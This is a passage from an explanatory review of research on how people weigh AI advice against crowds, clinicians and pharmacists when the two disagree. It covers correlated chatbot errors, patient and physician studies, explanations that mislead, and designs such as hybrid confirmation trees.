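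The difference was larger on difficult photographs, by about 0.04 in each of the three experiments. In the second experiment, where each participant saw both labels, the preference for the algorithm on easy photographs was too small to distinguish from no preference. People relied more on both sources when the task was hard, but their reliance on the algorithm increased more than their reliance on the crowd.

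People who preferred one algorithm to 5,000 people weren't necessarily making a mistake, because averaging removes errors that go in different directions but not errors that people share. If most people underestimate large crowds, their average will too, but an algorithm trained on correct counts might not. The shared error could well be larger in difficult photographs, which would also justify relying more on the algorithm for those.

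In the third experiment, half the advice was double the true number. Participants weighted this advice 0.11 less than the correct advice when it supposedly came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it supposedly came from the algorithm. This fits the earlier finding that people are less forgiving of a machine's mistakes, although the gap was small.

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. Always showing the second opinion led people to follow the AI less often when it was wrong, but also to reject it more often when it was right. The second opinion therefore made people more cautious about the AI, but not more selective about when to follow it.

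The number of advisers can matter when a patient asks for a second opinion. *Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?* (2025) compares collective advice from a medical AI and physicians on whether to have a biopsy after a mammogram. A second radiologist's agreement should count for more if they read the images without knowing the first one's conclusion than if they began with the first one's report, because it provides more new evidence. But even two radiologists who work separately may miss the same faint sign of a tumour.

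### Several chatbots against one person

The same reasoning applies when the AI side has more voices. Suppose the pharmacist is right 95% of the time about drug interactions and disagrees with three chatbots, each right 85% of the time. If the chatbots err independently, they have a 91% chance of being right. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 23%, the same as if the woman had asked only one. Whether she should believe the pharmacist therefore depends on how much the chatbots have in common, which she can't see.

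Different chatbots can make the same mistake because many models learn from similar collections of text. Those that search the web may also find the same misleading page. A user who sees several chatbots agree may therefore have learned only that an answer is widespread, even if it is wrong.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues hints at this. Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, were more accurate overall, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. But the benefit of consulting another AI was clear only when the first chatbot was right, and was not detectable when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions on which conflicting sources tend to confuse chatbots, so a second AI may often have made the same mistake. Participants also decided for themselves whether to consult another AI,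 so those who did may have differed from the others in other ways.

*More Isn't Always Better* tested how people respond to several AIs. In its main study, 260 people made 50 yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, and each AI was right exactly 70% of the time. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the AI, or most of the AIs, disagreed with them.

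| Prediction | One AI | Five AIs, all agreeing | Five AIs, four against one | Five AIs, three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Unanimous AIs were much more persuasive than a single AI. On questions about reoffending and dating, however, one dissenter reduced the majority's influence to about that of a single AI. When the AIs split three to two, people switched even less often than with a single AI and became less confident in their answers.

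If the AIs had made their mistakes independently, a three-to-two majority would have been exactly as reliable as one AI, because the two opposing votes cancel two of the majority's three. The researchers suggest that people may have given the majority too little weight because the disagreement confused them. But the AIs were probably also more likely to disagree on hard cases, where even the majority would often be wrong.

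More AIs did not steadily improve people's predictions. Participants with three AIs were more accurate than those with one on income (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly more accurate on reoffending. Those with five AIs were not significantly more accurate than those with one on any task. If the AIs had erred independently, someone who always followed the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five.

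These AIs made correlated errors. They were simple statistical models that had learned from samples of the same 500 cases, and a language model turned their reasons into sentences. The results for income suggest that their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. When participants disagreed with all five AIs, they switched 88% of the time and ended up right 56% of the time. The AIs were therefore right in at most 68% of these disagreements, even if they were right every time someone refused to switch. Five independent AIs with the same accuracy would have been right in about 97% of disagreements with such a participant. The 68% is uncertain because it is an average over only 28 people, but it is hard to reconcile with a figure near 97%.

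People were also more likely to give up correct answers when the AIs were unanimous. With three AIs, participants who were right about someone's income kept their answer 21% of the time when all three contradicted them, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating. One dissenting AI can therefore help people keep a correct answer, but the experiment didn't test a human dissenter, who might have had more or less influence.

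Some participants seem to have treated agreement as evidence. One who kept meeting AIs with a different view wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others described feeling pressure to go along, even though they were alone with a computer. In a further study with 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no detectable difference to how often people followed them.

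Neither this experiment nor the one by Bogert and colleagues compared advisors who shared a source with advisors who did not, so neither shows whether people allow for shared sources. In a proper test, researchers would show people the same agreement twice, saying once that the advisors had worked independently and once that they had learned from the same data. People who allow for shared sources should find the agreement less convincing when the advisors learned from the same data.

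Allowing for this may be harder with chatbots than with people. The woman can ask her sister and her neighbour where they heard about the cold remedy, and may learn that both heard about it from the same friend. Three chatbots with different names and wording look like separate informants, but a company could be running one model under all three names. If she doesn't know that, she may think three sources disagree with the pharmacist when only one does.

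## When an AI contradicts a clinician or the evidence

Many people now consult both a chatbot and a clinician about the same health problem. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who use chatbots for health information why they do so, 42% said they wanted to learn more about a clinician's diagnosis, and 29% said they wanted help deciding whether to see a clinician.

In a survey of 5,111 American adults, 85% got health information from clinicians at least sometimes and 22% from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. Pew Research Center found that most people who get health information from chatbots do not rate it as highly accurate. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* reports that 42% of adults in an Ohio State University poll were open to AI in their own care,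 down from 52% in 2024. These figures show which sources people use and approve of, but not whether they would believe a clinician or a chatbot when the two disagree.

A few researchers have asked about disagreements directly. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested, accurate algorithm, and only 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. As future physicians, the students have an obvious interest in this answer. Patients are less decided. Karger (2026), in *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, asked 34 German patients to imagine that an AI had found signs of a serious disease such as multiple sclerosis, but that their physician doubted it. One patient would have trusted the AI and accepted treatment. A minority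 would have trusted the physician without reservation, and most wanted a third opinion, nearly always involving another physician.

Seeking a third opinion is sensible if there is time, and none of the four views of whom people believe predicts that they will do so. But the patients were mostly well educated and comfortable with technology, and they talked in groups about an illness they didn't have. Someone waiting for treatment may not be able to see another specialist for months.

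### Two readings of the same scan

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) provides the best evidence on what patients do when an AI and a clinician disagree. In the study, 1,606 American adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer, and each read one set of results. A low-risk reading described a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% chance of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. A medium-risk reading described a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5–15% chance and recommended further imaging immediately. Participants then chose between the two recommendations and rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6.

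| Radiologist's reading | AI's reading | Agreement with the radiologist | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | None | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 4.01 | 47.9% |

People were much less willing to follow a radiologist who saw less risk than the AI. They also rated that radiologist lower, at an average of 6.82 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. An AI that agreed with the radiologist made almost no difference.

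People could have responded this way without trusting the AI more than the radiologist. A patient who trusts both equally and averages the midpoints of their ranges, 1.5% and 10%, would estimate a risk of about 6%, which is in the range labeled medium in the results. Further imaging is a reasonable choice at that risk, whichever of the two gave the higher estimate.

The bottom two rows of the table allow a fairer comparison, because both groups saw the same pair of readings with the sources swapped. When the radiologist recommended immediate imaging and the AI recommended waiting, 64.5% of participants chose imaging. When the AI recommended imaging and the radiologist recommended waiting, 52.1% did. Participants therefore favored the radiologist's recommendation over the AI's by about 12 percentage points, but many were also cautious enough to follow whichever source indicated more danger.

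Madanay and colleagues conclude that radiologists may not be penalized for recommending more testing than an AI. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because no group heard a radiologist recommend immediate imaging without an AI. Even when people heard only a radiologist's recommendation to wait, 37% chose immediate imaging. A radiologist who recommended immediate imaging might well have persuaded more than 64.5% to have it if no AI had called the nodule low-risk.

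Patients' prior preferences also mattered. The researchers asked participants whether they generally prefer to wait and do only what is necessary, or to take action and do everything possible. Compared with people in the middle, those who preferred action agreed more with a radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI did (by 0.82 points) and less with one who recommended less (by 0.47 points). This fits the idea that people side with whoever agrees with them. But when a radiologist overruled the AI's alarm, people who preferred to wait did not agree with the radiologist significantly more than those in the middle did. Even a patient who dislikes tests may find it hard to ignore a 5–15% chance of cancer once somebody has mentioned it.

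The woman with the prescription is in the opposite situation, because her pharmacist is the one who sees danger. If she reacts as these participants did, she will probably follow the pharmacist, partly because the pharmacist is human and partly because heeding the warning is safer. A preference for the safer answer favors the AI when it contradicts a reassuring doctor, but not when it contradicts a worried one.

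### Doubts about the doctor

Disagreement can also change what patients think of the doctor as a person. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online session with "Dr. Alex" about the stresses in their lives. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common form of talking therapy, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

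Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it. Disagreement made them see more medical uncertainty and, less predictably, think the doctor was lazier. The rise in perceived uncertainty was especially strong among people who thought machines were more accurate and objective than humans. Uncertainty is a fair response to conflicting opinions, but laziness is a judgement about the doctor's effort for the patient, so a disagreement about treatment can make a doctor seem less well-meaning as well as less competent.

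Dr. Alex was also a chatbot, because human doctors could not have given so many patients the same experience. The effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like, which suggests that the effects would also occur with a human doctor. But those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how involved they were in the session. The researchers measured impressions of the doctor, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have refused the therapy because CareBot objected.

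Patients may trust a doctor less if the doctor seems to depend on an AI, even when they know of no disagreement between the two. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, had 489 people in Germany imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Participants trusted the doctor's decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only highlighted features in the images (5.00 versus 5.37 on a seven-point scale). In a second experiment with 570 people, this difference disappeared when the doctor examined the images before seeing the AI's suggestion.

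These participants never learned whether the AI and the doctor agreed. In their comments, many worried that an AI's mistake could influence the doctor's judgement. The worry makes sense because a doctor's opinion, like a second radiologist's, is more informative to the patient when formed independently. However, the loss of trust did not significantly reduce people's willingness to follow the advice.

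### Patients who have already asked a chatbot

These experiments used imaginary patients or a simulated doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) instead interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked an AI about their own health, and surveyed 546 others.

Most interviewees said that AI had strengthened or maintained their trust in physicians. One had stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the physician both gave recent meals as a more likely cause, and the patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis and trusted the physician more. This agreement was a good reason for more trust, because the two sources had independently contradicted the patient's suspicion.

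Others used AI to understand a diagnosis after a rushed appointment. Some became less suspicious that their physician was overprescribing after reading why a treatment might be necessary. An AI can increase trust in a clinician's advice even when it adds no information about whether the advice is correct.

Small differences, for instance over the choice of medication or the cost of treatment, usually led patients to ask questions or see another physician. In one case, an AI had told a patient with inflamed gums that rinsing them might relieve the pain. The dentist recommended pulling the tooth, but the patient was afraid and asked about the rinse. The dentist agreed that it could help and tried it first. Because the dentist could judge the AI's suggestion, the patient did not have to decide which of them to believe.

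In a larger disagreement, by contrast, a patient came to trust a physician less, much as people lose trust in any informant who turns out to have been wrong. An AI had suggested that the patient's radiating pain could be shingles, a viral infection that usually causes a rash. The physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. Another physician later confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the examination found nothing wrong.

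The physician may not have made a mistake, though, because checking for a more dangerous cause can be good medicine even when the test is negative. Patients who treat every negative test as the doctor's mistake will underrate cautious doctors and overrate a chatbot that happened to name the final diagnosis. The AI gained credibility with this patient, who still relied on physicians for confirmation and treatment.

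Many patients hid that their questions came from an AI because they feared the physician would take this as distrust. Those who did mention it generally said the physician had responded well, although patients who expected a friendly response may have been more likely to mention it. Hiding the source makes a disagreement harder to resolve, because a pharmacist who doesn't know that a chatbot called two medicines safe together can't explain what the chatbot overlooked. A patient who presents a chatbot's theory as a personal hunch may also steer the physician toward it and then mistake the physician's agreement for independent confirmation.

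The survey supports the interviews only weakly. People who reported that AI and physicians had agreed also trusted physicians somewhat more, but people who already trust physicians may be more inclined to notice agreement. The survey also did not require the AI consultation and the medical visit to concern the same illness. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their trust in physicians as a source of health information at 3.82, in AI chatbots at 3.66, and in family or friends at 3.63. All of them had recently used AI for health advice, so the general population might trust AI less.

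### Poor answers that seem as good as a doctor's

Bad medical answers often look like good ones, and when they do, a patient can't sensibly weigh a chatbot against a doctor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health forum and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. The study later appeared in the journal NEJM AI, according to Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*.

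In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI's, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| AI's, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice were small enough to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people who guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time.

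Part of the reason may be that the doctors wrote badly. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand overall. When one person asked whether medical cannabis would interact with two blood-pressure medicines and a pacemaker, the doctor began by objecting to how the question described pacemakers and ended abruptly with "zero basis to believe healthy". The AI explained that research was limited and advised asking a clinician before combining them. Hedrih points out that doctors who volunteer on a forum may not be giving their best answers.

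The "low accuracy" class also included answers that were doubtful rather than plainly false, such as those on which three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". The study is therefore good evidence that laypeople can't reliably judge medical answers by reading them, but weaker evidence that they will accept dangerous ones.

No participant saw two conflicting answers to the same question. A doctor's reply that looks mediocre alone might be much more persuasive beside an AI's answer if it points out a specific danger that the AI missed. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled answers at random as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but the label did not increase trust in inaccurate ones. Real patients usually know which answer came from their doctor, so the blind ratings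 probably overstate how favourably they would judge a poor AI answer against their doctor's.

Six physicians who did not know the source of the answers saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors', while three who did know rated the AI's lower. The two groups were very small and made up of different physicians, so some may have been stricter than others. But together with the medical students' opinions, the result suggests that clinicians are wary of AI when asked to judge it.

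### Physicians who followed a wrong label

People may be less wary when an AI's opinion comes as part of a task. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct an AI after seeing evidence that it was wrong. The evidence was the outcome of the physicians' own decisions, so they could discover the mistake without trusting another person.

In each of two experiments, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented illness. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and not at all in the second. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness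 for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and AI's label | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Physicians gave the drug to | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
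| 2, high sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The 105 physicians in the first experiment and the 118 in the second gave the drug far more often to patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive. After 60 patients, they still believed it worked better for that group. Random variation can't explain this, because it would have made the drug look better for the "low sensitivity" patients about as often.

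In the first experiment, physicians followed the label and withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "low sensitivity". Roughly seven more of those patients would have recovered with the drug. In the second experiment, physicians gave patients an ineffective drug and came to believe it worked.

Following the AI also changed the evidence that physicians saw. Because they trusted its label, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, which raised that group's recovery rate. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of these patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared these overall rates would mistake the difference for evidence that the AI had been right about who would benefit.

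To find the error, a physician would have to compare treated patients across the two labels and see that 70% recovered either way. To find that the drug was useless in the second experiment, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and following the label left few untreated. A typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. About 16 of those 23 recovered, which could suggest that the drug worked unless the physician noticed that about five of the seven untreated patients recovered too. A physician who treated everyone with that label would have had no untreated patients to compare them with.

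The ratings suggest that physicians mostly ignored the untreated patients. In both experiments, whether the drug worked or not, physicians rated it at nearly 70 for the "highly sensitive" group, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Someone who looked only at treated patients would see no difference between the experiments. The physicians in the second experiment did give the drug less often, so they may have noticed something, but their final ratings hardly reflect it.

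It isn't clear that this has much to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users without explicitly describing the labels as an AI's. No group of physicians received the same labels from a human specialist, who might have misled them just as much. Physicians' general attitudes to AI also did not predict how often they gave the drug. The experiments are therefore little evidence that people side with machines because they are machines, but they do show that medical training is not enough to keep physicians from being misled by a wrong classification.

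Real physicians also have more information than a label, including a patient's history, test results and colleagues' opinions. Researchers have usually tested the guidelines physicians use on far more than 60 patients, so physicians are often right to follow a classification over their own impressions. The study's researchers had not told participants whether anyone had tested this AI, and a warning that it was experimental might have made them examine the results more closely.

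Outside the clinic, a chatbot can similarly prevent people from gathering evidence. If it tells a user that a symptom is harmless and the user therefore doesn't see a doctor, no doctor will contradict it. The user may then remember the chatbot as reliable because the symptom went away or because nobody found its cause. Some of the patients Ding and Wang interviewed had the opposite experience. One usually avoided hospitals but went after an AI warned against delay, so a physician could check the AI's opinion.

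People sometimes follow an AI even when they have contrary evidence. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants' decisions affected real payments to themselves and others. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much, following it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for the person advised, and sometimes for others. Unlike the experiments with physicians, this one suggests that the AI label itself is a cause. The task was deliberately not specific to any field, so it is weaker evidence of how a clinician would treat a lab result that contradicts an AI.

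### Explanations and the picture in front of the user

An AI's explanation can also affect how people interpret evidence they are looking at. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs of skin and asked whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave an answer for each photograph, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only this answer and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or an explanation in words from a language model. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026.

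The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed with the AI's help, in percentage points.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They made people more likely to follow the AI but not much better at telling when they should. When the AI was right, people found the written explanations persuasive even if dermatologists had judged them low quality.

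For example, the AI classified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the language model explained that one half did not match the other. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a layperson could look at the photograph and feel that the evidence supported the AI. A dermatologist would know that harmless moles can look like this too. The explanation described a real feature, but it also drew people's attention to that feature and presented it as a sign of melanoma. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that a less experienced user may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

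Explanations in words raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points, and the AI's answer with only its confidence raised it by 4.8, because ten of the 12 answers were right. The methods did not differ significantly overall, but the larger losses may make the explanations look more harmful than they were. If the effects in the table held for AIs of other accuracies, explanations in words would raise accuracy more than confidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

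People also had more room to get worse than to improve. Their accuracy without help was about 70%. If it was similar on the photographs the AI got right and the ones it got wrong, a correct AI could raise it by at most 30 points, while a wrong one could lower it by up to 70. The observed rise of 13.4 points was 45% of the possible gain, and the observed fall of 21.1 points was 30% of the possible loss. Participants may therefore have resisted wrong answers somewhat more than right ones. But the photographs the AI got wrong were probably also harder for people, which would narrow or even remove the difference.

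Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. The AI's help raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 21 percentage points, and its wrong answers had almost no effect on accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas laypeople may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

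This is plausible, but the physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen much, because their first diagnosis, made without help, was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as one who ignored the AI. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. More of the students than the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which the researchers call being "deferential". Even this measure partly reflects knowledge, since someone who can't identify a difficult rash will count as deferential even if they ignored the AI.

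In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with an AI's predictions and explanations than with its predictions alone. The improvement did not depend on their experience. The primary care physicians gained least from explanations in words, although the differences between methods were not significant. Dermatologists may get more from an explanation because they can check each feature it mentions against the image.

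Physicians may also check an AI less carefully if they see its answer before forming their own. Among primary care physicians who received explanations in words, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is about four people. The German participants who wanted their eye doctor to examine the images first had a reasonable concern, but this result is weak evidence for it.

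## Designs that keep human correction influential

If the pharmacist is right and the chatbot is wrong, the woman should believe the pharmacist. But if a designer achieved this by making users distrust chatbots, users would also reject the chatbots' good advice. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 85% of the time and the person 70%, a user who always sided with the person would be wrong in most disagreements. A good design therefore leads people to accept a human's valid corrections without discounting an AI that is right.

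Giving humans more weight can be harmful even when they are professionals. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the company's system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On cases like these, a design that made patients trust the physician more would mostly have led them to the wrong diagnosis.

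### Telling users how accurate the AI is

Users often don't find out whether a chatbot was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback trusted a bad AI as much as a good one. A designer can partly make up for this by stating how often the AI is right on the kind of question the user is asking.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave participants five transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The AI was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Only some participants learned how accurate the AI was.

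Participants who didn't know how bad the worst AI was were less accurate with it than they had been alone. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided this loss. The best AI made people more accurate whether or not they knew its record. Disclosure therefore reduced reliance on a bad AI without reducing reliance on a good one, which is what a design should do. Bhattacharya and colleagues think this happened because people already expected an AI about as good as the best one, so only those with a worse AI learned something new from its record.

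With the worst AI, disclosure could at most prevent harm, because the experiment allowed people to switch only to the AI's answer. This AI picked the right contestant 20% of the time, so each of the other two had a 40% chance of being right on average. Someone whose guess matched the AI's should therefore have changed it, but couldn't.

The researchers also knew the AI's accuracy on the very transcripts that participants read, whereas a company can offer only an average from past tests. If the chatbot is worse on drug interactions than on medicine in general, that average would make the woman trust it too much. Testing each topic separately takes time and money, and the company must repeat the tests for every new model. Even with an accurate figure, the woman would also need to know how often pharmacists are right.

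*First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of speed dates, in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust in it.

### Recording the human judgement first

People who see an AI's answer before they have thought about a question may never form an opinion that could correct it. They may also stop noticing that they don't know the answer, which leaves them little reason to ask someone else, such as a pharmacist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake withheld judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it.

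One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, pasted their answers into the AI, read its analysis and revised their answers if they wished. The AI was supposed to compare its own diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both.

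Physicians scored 75% before getting the AI's opinion, 82% after getting it as a second opinion, and 85% when they got it first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but physicians who got the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Answering first therefore didn't make physicians more accurate and may have made them less so. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians in this trial had more to gain from listening to it than resisting it. Having people answer first should help more when they have information the AI lacks.

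Recording physicians' first answers also shows what the AI changed. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 after physicians heard the AI's opinion. A hospital that kept only the final answers could not identify the 12 cases where scores fell.

People can still be swayed by an AI after committing to their own answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, whether or not this improved the estimate, and time pressure seemed to increase the pull. People who are confident in their first answer seem to be swayed less. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least sure of their own and 36% of the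 time when they had been surest. This resistance is useful if confident people are usually right, but it also makes them less likely to correct their mistakes.

The doctor-first order can also make the AI's opinion less independent. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. If the AI has copied the physician, its agreement doesn't show that the physician is right. A hospital could avoid this by giving the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has finished, though the trial didn't test this.

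The doctor-first order may increase patients' trust even if accuracy stays the same. Participants in a study by Schaffernak and colleagues saw this order as a safeguard against doctors relying too much on AI.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

An organisation can have a person and an AI judge each case independently, instead of asking the person to weigh the AI's advice. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* calls this design the hybrid confirmation tree (HCT).

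The researchers simulated this procedure using over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as recognising skin cancer, deepfakes and false headlines. They calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI, then compared the results with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice in the ordinary way. The HCT was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

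The HCT was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide, even though it made correct human objections less influential. When people who disagreed with the AI were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time after seeing its advice, while the second person in the HCT sided with a correct first person only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the HCT sided with it 71% of the time. The AI was right more often than it was wrong, so the HCT gained more accuracy in the second case than it lost in the first. Someone who cared only about protecting human corrections would have chosen the less accurate procedure.

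If everyone makes errors independently, the accuracy of the HCT is easy to calculate. Let a be the AI's accuracy, h the first person's and t the second person's:

accuracy = a × h + t × [h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a]

The first term is the share of cases in which the AI and the first person are both right. The bracketed expression is the share in which they disagree, and the second person gets a share t of those right. If the AI is right 85% of the time and each person 70%, the AI and the first person are both right in 595 of 1,000 cases and disagree in 360. The second person decides 252 of those 360 correctly, which brings the overall accuracy to 84.7%.

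The table compares this with one person who is right 70% of the time without AI advice. When the AI disagrees, the person responds as people did in the datasets, adopting its answer 34% of the time when it is right and rejecting it 80% of the time when it is wrong.

| AI's accuracy alone | One person with AI advice | HCT, second person right 70% of the time | HCT, second person right 90% of the time |
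|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74.2% | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| 85% | 76.6% | 84.7% | 91.9% |
| 95% | 79.0% | 88.9% | 95.3% |

If an AI is right 85% of the time, a majority vote of the AI and two people who are each right 70% of the time is almost as accurate as following the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, adding the two human votes lowers accuracy by six percentage points, because the people too often outvote the AI when it is right. The two methods are equally accurate when the AI is right about 84.5% of the time. This is why, in the earlier calculation, an AI at 85% and two people who disagreed with it were almost equally likely to be right.

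As AI improves, therefore, the second person has to be more accurate than the first. In the table, an expert who is right 90% of the time brings the HCT slightly above the best AI. In the datasets, people in the least accurate third gained 17 percentage points over ordinary AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties, but lost about one point when the second person was also from the bottom third. Experts are expensive, but they would be needed only when the first person and the AI disagree.

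But those disagreements are fairly common, at 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The formula is also optimistic, because people and AIs often find the same cases hard. If errors were independent, a second person who is right 70% of the time would side with a correct first person 70% of the time, but in the datasets this happened only 47% of the time. The HCT did worse than ordinary advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

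The woman could use a version of this procedure by asking a second pharmacist, preferably without saying what the first one thought. But she shouldn't just follow the majority. Suppose each pharmacist is right 95% of the time, the chatbot is right 85% of the time, and the second pharmacist says the medicines are safe. If all three err independently and she initially thought safe and unsafe equally likely, the pharmacists' answers cancel out, leaving an 85% chance that the medicines are safe. The remaining 15% chance that they aren't may still be a good reason to skip the cold remedy.

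Asking a peer is easier than finding an expert, but people who see a peer's opinion beside the AI's have to weigh the two themselves. Lu, Wang and Yin found that always showing a second opinion made people reject more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they relied less on wrong advice in some cases without rejecting more of the right advice. Letting people choose may therefore work better than always showing a second opinion, provided that they recognise when they need one.

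### Choosing when to show the AI's opinion

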